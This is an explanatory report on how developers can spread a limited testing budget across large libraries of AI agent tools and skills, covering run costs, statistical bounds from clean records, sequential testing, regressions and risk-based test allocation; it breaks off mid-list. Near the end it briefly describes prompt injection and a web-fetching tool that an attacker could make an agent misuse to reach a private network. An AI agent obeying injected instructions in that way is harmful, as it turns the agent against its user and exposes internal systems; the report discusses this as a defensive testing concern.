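# Allocating limited testing across large libraries of AI agent tools and skills

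## Agent tools, skills and the number of tests they call for

An AI agent is a system built around a large language model that works towards a goal over many steps, deciding at each step what to do next. The model on its own only produces text, so to search the web, change a file or send a payment it needs tools, which are functions that it can ask other software to run. For jobs with an established procedure, developers also give the agent skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that it loads when a task seems to need them. A developer may maintain hundreds of tools and skills, and there are far more useful tests than anyone can pay for, so before each release someone has to decide which tools and skills to test, how often, and alongside which others.

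### Tools and skills

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how agents use these tools. A server publishes its tools, each with a name, a schema (the list of inputs it accepts) and usually a description. The program that hosts the agent fetches this list and shows it to the model. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs, then the program makes the call and returns the result to the model. So a tool with bug-free code can still fail if the model picks it for the wrong job or fills in the wrong values.

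Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name and description, followed by its instructions. The folder may also contain other documents and scripts. When a session starts, the agent sees only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If one looks relevant, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md and may then open other files in the folder or run a script. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, so the agent reads them only when it has a form to fill in.

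Because skills load in stages, an agent can keep many available without using much of its context. According to rough figures in Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, a name and description take about 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a full SKILL.md about 500, and reference files 2,000 or more. The names and descriptions of 300 skills would therefore add about 15,000 tokens to the start of a session, which is manageable. But the agent has to choose among those 300 skills from a sentence or two about each.

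Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, liken a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine. A tool does one thing through a fixed interface, while a skill has its own conditions for use, a series of steps (some of which may call tools) and a rule for when to stop. This makes a skill harder to check in advance. A program can check a tool call against the tool's schema before anything runs, but Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, rate skills as only partly verifiable before use.

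In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) counts six structurally different things that papers call skills, including code functions, stored memories and small add-ons to a model's weights. Developers mostly ship skills as folders with a SKILL.md file. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that nine support some form of this format.

### Libraries and workspaces

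A library is all the tools and skills that a developer maintains or offers. A workspace is the set available to an agent in one session. The two can differ in size by a factor of a hundred. This matters for testing because the developer is responsible for the whole library, but an agent can use only what is in its workspace.

Public registries, where authors post skills for anyone to install, are larger still and have grown fast. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, held 33,399 listings in March 2026, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub had passed 85,000 by November, and that SkillNet held over 500,000 skills and the index SkillsMP over 4 million SKILL.md files. The best recent figure for tools comes from Tang and colleagues, who reported in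 October 2026 that they had extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from the code of servers listed on 17 marketplaces.

These totals contain a lot of repetition. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, found that 58.73% of the 1.43 million skills they analysed shared a name with another. Skills can share a name without being copies, but there are many copies too. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, still had 1,877,981 distinct files after grouping identical ones on the code-hosting site GitHub.

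Few developers have anywhere near a million items. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's staff had hundreds of skills in active use in June 2026. A July 2026 crawl in *@skills* (2026) found 56,804 skill folders in 1,133 public repositories. The top fifteen repositories held 51% of the skills it fetched. That works out to an average of about 1,900 skills in each of those fifteen and about 25 in each of the others. Some of the fifteen are registries that gather other people's work.

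Workspaces seem to have even fewer skills. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) used a standard pool of four skills in its experiments because four was the median among 313 fairly popular repositories with more than one skill. The number available in a session is probably higher, since people also install personal skills and plugins that do not appear in public repositories.

### Why one run settles little

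A run is one execution of an agent on one test task. Suppose a tester gives an agent with a new skill one suitable task, and the run succeeds. That result is likely if the skill works 19 times in 20, but it is also more likely than not if the skill works three times in five, so one successful run does little to show which rate is closer to the truth.

Agents do vary this much. Destefanis and colleagues point out that the model selects skills probabilistically and that no compiler or type checker verifies the selection. Chen and colleagues had a coding agent search ClawHub three times for skills to handle one spreadsheet task, and the searches found 11 distinct skills in total. Lee and colleagues cite a benchmark called CAR-bench. In its hardest category, leading agents passed all three repeats of a task less than half the time, although they passed at least one more often.

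The variation compounds when a task needs several skills. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open four skills and opens each with probability 0.6. If the four choices are independent and the agent never recovers from a miss, it opens all four in 0.6⁴ of runs, or about 13%. Real agents sometimes do recover, and one choice may well affect the next, so the figure only illustrates how an agent can be tolerably reliable at opening each skill but unreliable on the whole task.

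Repeating the same test averages out the variation, but it leaves other doubts, such as whether a skill that works alone may fail alongside others. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, found that installing a second skill for the same job drew about one run in five away from the first. The agent still completed its tasks as often as before, so a tester who checked only for completion would have missed the change.

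Test results also go out of date. Google maintains a public library of skills for its cloud products, and Samborski (2026), in *Behind the scenes*, warns that a skill that works today might break tomorrow after a change to an underlying service, the model or the harness (the program that runs the model, supplies its context and carries out its tool calls). This can happen without any edit to the skill, so Google re-evaluates the full library every week. A test result holds for one agent in one workspace on one date, and applying it to another agent, workspace or date is a guess, though often a reasonable one.

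### What it costs to test every skill alone

An agent's success rate with a skill installed reflects both what the skill adds and what the agent could do anyway. If the agent completes a task in nine out of ten runs with the skill, the skill may have helped a lot or not at all, depending on how often the agent succeeds without it. A paired evaluation separates the two by running the same task with and without the skill while holding everything else fixed, including any other skills in the workspace. Nine successes with the skill and four without would suggest that it helps. If the agent succeeds seven times with the skill and nine without, that could indicate a regression, where the skill causes the agent to fail a task it could previously complete.

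Pairing doubles the bill. The number of runs, in a formula from the NVIDIA researchers Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, is

**skills × agents × test cases × attempts × 2**

An agent here means a particular model in a particular harness, so the same model in two harnesses counts as two agents. A test case is one task with a way of judging the outcome. Attempts are repeats of the same case, and the factor of 2 accounts for running with and without the skill. The product is an upper limit, because a tester who only wants to know whether the agent can ever pass a case may stop at the first success.

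Take an invented library of 120 skills, which its developer offers with a single agent. Each skill has four test cases, and the developer wants five attempts at each. The evaluation budget, meaning the testing that the developer can afford before a release, is 6,000 runs. Testing every skill alone then takes

120 × 1 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 4,800 runs.

Each skill gets 40 runs, 20 with it and 20 without, which leaves 1,200 of the 6,000 budgeted runs unused. Adding a second agent, using eight cases per skill instead of four, or making ten attempts per case instead of five would each raise the total to 9,600 runs, which exceeds the budget. With nothing else changed, the library could grow to 150 skills before the budget ran out.

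The budget of 6,000 runs per release is invented, but Yan and colleagues give some idea of what it would cost. Their 6,368 runs on coding tasks took 542 hours of agent time, about five minutes each, and they put the cost of their full design at about $5,550, or roughly a dollar a run. At those rates, 6,000 runs would cost around $6,000 and take about 500 hours, not counting the time people spend reading failed runs to find out what happened. Longer tasks or more expensive models would raise the cost. A developer with more money could buy more runs, which would help considerably in testing single skills.

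### What it costs to test combinations

Testing how skills behave together takes many more runs than testing them individually. A library of 120 skills contains 120 × 119 ÷ 2 = 7,140 pairs and 280,840 groups of three. If the developer tests each pair on the same four cases, with five attempts at each, and saves money by running only with both skills present, each pair needs 20 runs.

| What the developer tests | How many | Runs | Budgets of 6,000 runs |
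|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill alone, with and without it | 120 | 4,800 | 0.8 |
| Each pair, 20 runs | 7,140 | 142,800 | about 24 |
| Each group of three, 20 runs | 280,840 | 5,616,800 | about 936 |

At a dollar a run, testing every pair would cost about $143,000, and testing every group of three would cost $5.6 million. A large company could pay for the pairs once, but hardly at every release. If the library doubles to 240 skills, the cost of testing each skill alone also doubles, but the number of pairs slightly more than quadruples, from 7,140 to 28,680.

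Most of these pairs will never be used together, and any sensible test plan will take advantage of that. A workspace of four skills contains only six pairs, and nobody installs a tax skill and a video-editing skill to use them on the same task. But users usually choose the workspace, not the developer, and they can combine any two of the 120 skills.

### The decisions a budget forces

The 6,000 runs will not cover everything, so the developer first has to choose between breadth and depth. Spreading the runs evenly over the library gives each skill 50. Concentrating them on 30 skills gives each of those 200, so the developer learns much more about those 30 but nothing about the other 90. An even spread, though the natural default, is hard to defend if some of the skills move money and others format meeting notes.

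Tests of single skills and tests of combinations draw on the same budget of runs. The 1,200 runs left after testing each skill alone are enough for 60 pairs at 20 runs each, fewer than one pair in a hundred. Cutting the attempts from five to three would reduce the single-skill tests to 2,880 runs and leave enough for 156 pairs, but that is only about 2% of all pairs, and every single-skill result would be less reliable. Further cuts of this kind can't free enough runs to test every pair, so the developer needs a way to pick the ones that matter.

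New items also compete with old ones for testing. A new skill has no record, which is a strong reason to test it first. Most of the library at any release will be old and largely unedited. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, reports that 58.5% had changed fewer than five times since their creation, and only 4% more than 20 times. If a release of the invented library adds or edits 12 skills, testing those 12 takes 480 runs, and repeating the tests of the other 108 takes 4,320. The developer can often skip the 108, but if the same release also moves to a new model, every old result comes from an agent that the developer no longer ships.

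Software testers have long faced all three decisions. They cannot try a program on every input or in every configuration, and after a change they must decide which old tests to run again. Yan and colleagues note that software engineers have also studied components that clash when installed together, such as packages with conflicting dependencies. Much of that experience applies to skills, but skills take more work to test. A program can usually detect a conflict between packages from their declared version requirements, before anything runs. When skills conflict, the model usually settles the conflict during the run, and it may settle it differently the next time.

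## How many runs one tool or skill needs

If the developer of the invented library tests every skill alone, each skill gets 20 runs with it installed, with five attempts at each of four test cases. The best possible result is 20 successes, which testers call a clean record, but even that is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose that a skill fails in a fraction p of runs, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record is improbable. A tester who sees one can therefore rule out every value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

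(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives **p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**.

For n = 20, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% at 95% confidence, so a skill that completes 20 runs without a failure could still fail about one time in seven. The 95% means that, over many uses, this method sets the bound below the true failure rate at most one time in 20.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound in 1983. For 20 runs the approximation gives 15%, which is a little high, but from about 100 runs the difference hardly matters.

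| Clean runs per skill | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a defect that shows in 5% of runs | Runs for 120 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 36% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8% | 6,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 12,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | almost none | 35,880 |

Bounding a skill's failure rate at 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, or 35,880 runs for the library. That is about six times the budget, not counting runs without the skill. A skill also needs a failure rate well below 1% to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would still fail at least once in 299 runs about a quarter of the time.

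The third column of the table comes from the same formula. A defect that shows in 5% of runs has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of not showing in any of 20 runs. If ten of the 120 skills had such a defect, the developer could expect to miss three or four of them.

A single failure in 20 runs raises the bound from 13.9% to 21.6%. The developer will probably then edit the skill, and the old runs are then weak evidence about the new version, because the edit may have introduced another fault. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that the only way to gain high confidence in a fix to critical software is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

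Tests designed to provoke a particular defect need far fewer runs. If a defect shows in 5% of ordinary runs but in half the runs on a task written to trigger it, five runs on that task will miss it only 3% of the time. Kaur makes the general point that the value of a clean result depends on how much more often a bad system would fail the test than an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's examples, a bad system fails 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10%. A single clean trial then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark designed to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. However, the developer must already suspect the defect, and a clean result on provoking tasks doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

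### When the runs are not independent

The 20 runs come from only four tasks. If all five attempts at each task always had the same outcome, the developer would effectively have four observations, and the bound would be 52.7%. Agents vary between attempts, so the right figure lies between 13.9% and 52.7%. Running 20 different tasks once each would solve this problem without adding runs, but someone would have to write 16 more tasks for every skill.

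Published results often leave this unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One came from repeated attempts at a single task, and another counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply serve as n in the formula. A reported 0% with no denominator is even less useful, because it may have been rounded down.

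The tasks must also resemble what users will ask for, in roughly the right proportions, because passing every run on easy tasks bounds the failure rate only for easy tasks.

Runs can share other causes too. In *AgentAssay*, a framework for detecting regressions in agents, Bhardwaj (2026) points out that some model providers cache replies to identical inputs, which makes attempts look more alike than they would in use. A provider may also update the model during a test, so that the early and late runs test different agents. Bhardwaj varies the sampling settings, shuffles the order of the runs and advises finishing the test within the usual time between model updates.

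Shared causes also matter after release. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows why a limit on the average rate is not enough. In its example, two events each have probability r on average, but one hidden condition decides both, so they happen together with probability r instead of r². Similarly, if an agent has the wrong currency set for a whole session, every payment in that session will be wrong. If the chance of one bad payment is 1%, the chance of two is also 1%, rather than the 0.01% it would be if the errors were independent.

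Finally, n should include only runs in which the failure could have happened. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested how often a checker accepted defective programs and found no such errors. The paper reports that an earlier version mistakenly used all 271 test programs as n, though only 209 were defective. That version gave an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate, when the data supported 1.8%.

With skills the mistake can be much larger, because an agent may never open the skill. In *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026), one agent opened a skill on only 5 to 14% of spreadsheet tasks. At that rate, the agent would read the skill's instructions in only one to three of 20 runs with the skill installed. After two runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 78%.

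### Stopping once the evidence suffices

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the answer is obvious early. If a skill fails its first five runs, the other 15 are hardly worth paying for. But a tester can't simply check the results of a fixed-size test after every run and stop when they look good, because each check is another chance to be fooled by luck. Sequential tests allow for the repeated checks in advance. Bhardwaj adapts the best-known one, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to agents. It works like this:

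1. The tester chooses an acceptable success rate and an unacceptable one, say 90% and 80%.
2. The tester chooses how often the test may err, say a 5% chance of failing an acceptable skill and a 10% chance of passing an unacceptable one.
3. A score starts at zero. After each run, the tester adds the logarithm of how likely that outcome is at 80% divided by how likely it is at 90%. A success adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118 and a failure adds ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693.
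4. The skill passes if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 and fails if it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89. Between those limits, testing continues.

With these settings, a skill passes after 20 successes in a row and is rejected after five failures in a row. Each failure offsets about six successes.

By the formulas in *AgentAssay*, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true success rate is exactly 90% or exactly 80%. The paper's worked example gives 34 runs at 80%, but its formula does not support that figure. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 100 runs. The saving is largest for very good and very bad skills and smallest for those in between. At a true rate of about 85%, the test averages around 80 runs and sometimes takes far more. A tester therefore needs a cap on the number of runs and a third verdict for skills that reach it.

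Bhardwaj calls this verdict "inconclusive" and uses it in fixed-size tests too. If an agent passes 45 of 50 runs and the required success rate is 85%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result doesn't show whether the agent meets the requirement. Raising the lower end of the interval above 85% would take about 200 runs at the same pass rate.

*AgentAssay* compared fixed tests of 100 runs with sequential tests, using four models on e-commerce, customer support and coding tasks. Every sequential test stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the fixed tests. But every agent passed every run, so neither kind of test had a drop in the pass rate to find, and both had a detection rate of zero. An unbroken string of successes produces this count of 22 when the required pass rate is close to 100%. The result confirms the arithmetic for agents that never fail, but it doesn't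 show how well sequential testing catches a skill that has got worse. Tests with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

*AgentAssay* also compares "fingerprints" of runs, which record details such as the tools used, the number of steps and the length of the output. These detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time according to the paper's main table, but 79% according to the text elsewhere. A change in behaviour may be harmless, so this figure is not the rate at which fingerprints catch regressions. The paper's largest saving, 100%, comes from analysing recordings of earlier runs. That can't show whether a new version of a skill is worse, because no recordings of the new version exist, and Bhardwaj accepts that a changed agent needs live runs.

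For the invented library of 120 skills, sequential tests to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one would take at least 2,400 runs with the skills installed, even if no run failed. If every skill had a true success rate of 90%, they would take about 6,480 runs. Fixed tests of 100 runs per skill would take 12,000. The developer could use the runs saved by sequential testing on the riskiest skills.

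Sequential testing can't lower the zero-failure bound, however. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that any valid test, including one that adapts as it goes, needs a minimum number of clean results. For a single attempt, a 1% failure rate and 95% confidence, that minimum is the same 299 runs, give or take rounding. Stopping early greatly reduces the number of runs needed to reject a bad skill, but not the number needed to certify a very good one.

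### Counting gains and regressions separately

So far, every failure has counted against the skill, whatever its cause. A paired evaluation also shows how the agent would have done without the skill, but the average difference can hide tasks that the skill breaks. A skill that fixes ten tasks and breaks nine has nearly the same average effect as one that fixes one task and breaks none, but users of the first skill lose nine tasks that used to work.

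Tank and Nama tested MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each agent attempted 486 office tasks: 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet edits. It attempted each task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, which automated skill-writers had produced from that agent's earlier failures. That makes 5,832 runs (486 tasks × 4 conditions × 3 agents) and 18 comparisons between a library and no skills (3 agents × 3 libraries × 2 sets of tasks).

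The libraries produced 553 gains (tasks that the agent failed without skills and passed with them) and 324 regressions (the reverse). Regressions occurred in all 18 comparisons and offset 59% of the gains. Counting regressions can change which library looks best. On the Treasury questions, the three libraries for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 10, 11 and 12 tasks but lost 2, 4 and 7, so the library with the most gains had the smallest net benefit.

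The run records suggest why skills sometimes do harm. In 59 of the 81 regressions on Treasury questions, the agent followed a skill's procedure and ended up with the wrong input. One question asked for the difference between public-works spending in 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent read the 1934 figure correctly as 549 and answered 142. With a skill that told it how to navigate the documents, it used 949 instead and answered 542. In another 14 regressions the agent never opened a skill, and Tank and Nama attribute the change to the skill descriptions in its context. They recommend testing with descriptions alone as a third condition. For the invented library, that would raise the number of runs from 4,800 to 7,200, so the developer could add the condition only for some skills.

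These numbers are uncertain because each agent attempted each task only once per condition. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of skill evaluations, gives an example. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a task, with or without the skill. If the two runs are independent, the run without the skill will succeed and the run with it will fail in a quarter of all pairs. Each of those pairs counts as a regression, even though the skill had no effect. The share of tasks that flip from success to failure therefore doesn't measure the share that the skill makes worse.

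This kind of noise adds equally to gains and regressions on average, so it cancels out of the net figure of 229 extra successes but pushes the ratio of regressions to gains towards one. The true harm is probably less than 59% of the true benefit, but nobody can tell how much less without repeated runs. The net benefit is also uncertain, because only three of the 18 comparisons remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

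Repeating each test a few times doesn't fix the problem. Zhang calculates that with three runs per condition, a skill with no effect will appear to do harm on 34% of tasks where the agent succeeds half the time. With the five attempts in the invented plan, the figure rises to 38%, because ties become rarer. About 180 of the library's 480 test cases would then seem to get worse by chance alone. If the agent normally succeeded 90% of the time, about 130 still would.

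Zhang suggests calculating a confidence interval for the skill's effect on each task, then reporting the share of tasks that have almost certainly got worse and the share that may have. The intervals must be wide enough to hold for all the tasks at once. With five attempts per condition and 480 cases, even a case that went from five successes to five failures would not count as almost certainly worse under the usual correction for multiple comparisons. Alternatively, a statistical model can pool information across tasks, but this requires assumptions about how the effect varies between them.

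A developer with this budget will get more reliable answers about whole skills than about individual cases, but will still detect only large effects. If the agent succeeds in all 20 runs without a skill, it must fail at least five of the 20 runs with it for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. By the formula in *AgentAssay*, a 90% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 80% requires 215 runs in each condition, which would use up the budget after 13 skills. Using the same tasks in both conditions should somewhat reduce the number of runs needed.

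Halving the size of the improvement you want to detect quadruples the number of runs you need. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement between agents takes about nine passes through a benchmark for each agent, while a one-point improvement takes 36.

The comparison should also include every run, even those in which the agent never opened the skill. Zhang shows how leaving those runs out can mislead. Suppose the agent normally succeeds half the time and opens a useless skill only in runs that would have succeeded anyway. If only those runs are counted, the skill will appear to raise the success rate from 50% to 100%. How often the agent opened the skill is still worth reporting.

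### Rare and costly errors

All these methods work poorly for errors that are rare but expensive. Suppose a payment tool is acceptable only if the agent pays the wrong account less than once in 10,000 runs. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 29,956 runs without an error, nearly five times the developer's entire budget of 6,000 runs. If the developer used the whole budget on this one tool and saw no errors, a rate of one in 2,000 would still be possible.

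Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, the system fails about once in ten billion hours, so a tester running 10,000 copies at the same time would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

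Littlewood and Strigini describe the same limit in terms of prediction. Someone who knows nothing about a program in advance and sees it run for some time without failure should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. For a skill, 20 clean runs justify roughly even odds that the next 20 will be clean, and users of a popular skill may get through those in a few minutes. Much stronger confidence has to come from something other than the test. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure, but can test for only a thousand, must expect nearly a million before testing begins.

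Neither paper sets a fixed limit for all systems. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the billion-to-one requirement takes only about 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all.

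The code of a payment tool may well be such a case, since a program can call it in a sandbox many thousands of times an hour. But each test of whether the agent decides to use the tool, and which account number it fills in, takes a full run. The developer can therefore make strong claims about the tool's code while knowing much less about how the agent will use it.

Cheaper runs would help only up to a point. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging results then became more important. Agent tests already have this problem. Tank and Nama rechecked 663 failed spreadsheet runs that contained formulas and found that 226 were correct, but the grading software could not evaluate the formulas. For a payment tool, passing an incorrect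 run is worse than failing a correct one. If the grader checks that a payment went through but not which account received it, even a million passing runs will not show whether any payment went to the wrong account.

For this kind of error, limiting the damage helps the developer more than adding runs. A payment function that rejects any account the user has not approved will stop a wrong payment however often the agent attempts one, and the developer can test that rule directly with a few thousand quick calls.

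## Ranking tools and skills by risk

The developer of the invented library could give the riskier skills more of the 6,000 runs. Software testers have allocated tests this way since at least the 1990s and call it risk-based testing. They mostly agree on the principle but disagree about how to measure risk and how many more tests a riskier item should get.

### Finding and scoring the risks

*A taxonomy of risk-based testing* (Felderer and Schieferdecker, 2019) describes a risk by its likelihood, the probability of a failure, and its impact, the harm the failure would cause in use. Multiplying the two gives the risk exposure. For example, a payment skill with a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss before the next release has an exposure of $1,000. A formatting skill with a 30% chance of causing $100 of extra work has an exposure of only $30, although it is more likely to fail. Testers identify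 the risks, estimate each exposure, focus their tests on the largest and track how the risks change. The estimates can come from a formula or from expert judgement, which ranges from gut feeling to checklists and failure records.

Bach's 1999 article *Risk-Based Testing* suggests two ways to find risks. A tester working "inside-out" asks a component's developer what could fail in it, what would trigger the failure and who would suffer, usually in a session of about an hour. A tester working "outside-in" checks which entries on a ready-made list apply. Bach's list of generic risks has 13 entries, including anything new, changed, complex, popular, critical, third-party or recently failed. Hour-long sessions for 120 skills would take three working weeks, so the developer of the invented library would do better to start with the list and save the sessions for skills that match several entries.

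Bach then rates each component as higher, normal or lower risk. A higher-risk component gets about twice the testing effort of a normal one, which gets about twice that of a lower-risk one. Bach offers these ratios as a rule of thumb, without supporting data. Bach also warns against simply counting the entries a component matches, since one that matches two may be riskier than one that matches five.

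### A banking system

*Risk Based Testing and Metrics* (Amland, 1999) describes how a software vendor used risk-based testing on a retail banking system with about 300 online transactions, 300 batch programs and 730,000 lines of code. The project took about 40 person-years between June 1994 and October 1995, and system testing accounted for about 22% of that. Programming ran late, and the vendor no longer had time to write a step-by-step script for every test. It agreed with the customer to test every function to a minimum level and add tests where the risk was highest.

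For the batch programs, the vendor calculated

**risk exposure = probability of a fault × (cost to customer + cost to vendor) ÷ 2.**

Managers, designers, programmers and product specialists met to score each cost from 1 to 3. To estimate the probability, they scored four indicators from 1 to 3, giving new or changed functionality and design quality a weight of 5 each, complexity a weight of 3 and size a weight of 1.

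The function "Close Account" scored 3 for complexity and 2 for everything else, which gives a weighted total of 31, or an average of 7.75 across the four indicators. Amland divides this by 10.5, the highest score the weights allow, to get a probability of 0.74. (The caption gives the divisor as 7.00, apparently by mistake.) The cost was 1 for the vendor and 3 for the customer, and multiplying the average of 2 by 0.74 gives an exposure of 1.48. The 0.74 is useful only for ranking the function against others, since nobody had any reason to think that "Close Account" was 74% likely to be faulty.

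For the online transactions, the vendor had less information and used a simpler method. The customer named the 20 transactions it considered most critical, and the vendor added any others in which testers found more than ten faults, so the ranking changed as results came in. A product specialist then tested each of these transactions until at least an hour had passed without an error.

Amland reports that testing ranked by risk took fewer hours than the vendor originally estimated for conventional testing. But nobody tested the same system conventionally, so the case doesn't show whether ranking by risk found more of the serious faults. It does provide some evidence that code complexity indicates risk, because the 15 online transactions with the most faults had, on average, twice the code complexity of the 15 with the fewest.

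It also shows that some kinds of test find few faults even in risky items. For online transactions with more than four functional errors, testers used automated regression testing to replay the recorded tests after repairs. This used 25% of the resources for online testing, covered 15% of the transactions and found 2.5% of the faults. Part of the problem was that testers shared a database and could damage each other's data. Repeating old test cases for an agent skill may likewise find fewer faults than writing new ones.

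### Testing in proportion to use

Amland's vendor estimated the probability of failure mostly from how the programmers had designed and built each function. John Musa, who worked on software reliability at Bell Labs, started instead from what people do with a product. He used an operational profile, which lists everything a system does and the probability of each operation. Testers divide their test cases among the operations in proportion to these probabilities. Musa (1993) points out in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* that if testing has to stop early, the most-used operations will already have had the most testing.

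*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams, 2014), a set of slides built on Musa's course, gives an example in which a system performs operation A 90% of the time and operation B 10% of the time. Each operation has ten faults, and finding and fixing a fault takes an hour. Splitting ten hours evenly leaves five faults in each operation, or 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults when weighted by use. Dividing the hours in proportion to use, with nine on A and one on B, leaves 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Spending all ten hours on A would leave only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so proportional allocation is a convenient rule but not the optimal one in this example.

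Its main weakness is that it gives rare operations few or no tests, even when their failure would be serious. Williams uses it to allocate 500 test cases for Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service that Musa adapted from a real AT&T project. Processing fax calls makes up 17% of use and gets 85 test cases. Recovering from a hardware failure makes up one operation in a million and gets none, although a failed recovery could take down the whole service. In the invented library, a payment skill that accounted for one use in 10,000 would get 0.6 of a run.

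Musa's method corrects the allocation by giving every operation at least one test case and multiplying the share given to critical operations. For example, the whole service is allowed to fail 100 times per million calls, but the target for hardware recovery is 0.025 failures per million, which is 4,000 times stricter. Multiplying hardware recovery's share by 4,000 gives 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases.

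The targets depend on the cost of failure. Course slides from RIT reproduce a table of Musa's that allows one failure an hour if each costs $1, one in 1,000 hours if each costs $1,000, and one in a million hours if each costs around $1 million. Every row comes to about $1 of expected loss per hour, so the table in effect limits risk exposure. With these targets, Musa's method is much closer to Amland's than it first appears.

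A developer can estimate an operational profile for skills from session logs, but the profile will change. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, notes that a reliability result is specific to the profile behind it. If users start giving an expenses skill foreign invoices, its record on domestic ones will be little help in predicting how well it handles them. Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, on StickyMinds, argues that even a profile with errors is far better than none. That is plausible for common operations, where an estimate of 15% instead of 17% hardly matters, but less convincing for rare ones, whose estimated frequency could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

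### What a developer can find out about a tool

Several entries on Bach's list apply directly to agents, but agents also act on text written by strangers. A web page or an email can contain instructions that the agent follows as if they came from the user, an attack called prompt injection. The following inputs for ranking risk are usually available before any test.

| Input | Helps to estimate | Where to find it |
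|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Loss | Whether the service offers an undo, a draft or a refund |
| Access rights | Loss | The permissions of the account that the tool uses |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Probability of failure | Whether the tool returns pages, emails or files that outsiders can write |
| Frequency of use | Loss, through the number of failures | Session logs |
| Recent change | Probability of failure | Version histories of the skill, its tools and the model |
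| Past failures | Probability of failure | Incident reports and earlier test runs |

Tool descriptions are a poor source for most of this information. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers on GitHub. Of these, 325 (18%) used annotations, an optional field where developers can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. About 65% of the descriptions stated only what the tool does, and 7% included security guidance.

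One tool in the study barely checked the web addresses it received, so an attacker could manipulate an agent into using it to fetch pages from the server's private network. Its description, "Convert a webpage to markdown", sounds harmless, so anyone who ranked tools by description would have put it near the bottom. Of the 53 vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected, 81% were of this general type, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation. A developer therefore has to look at a tool's code and credentials to judge its access rights.

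A single score per skill also hides what might go wrong with it. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, starts from kinds of failure. The framework is for products such as healthcare and clinical research systems, and it has six categories:

- factual errors and omissions
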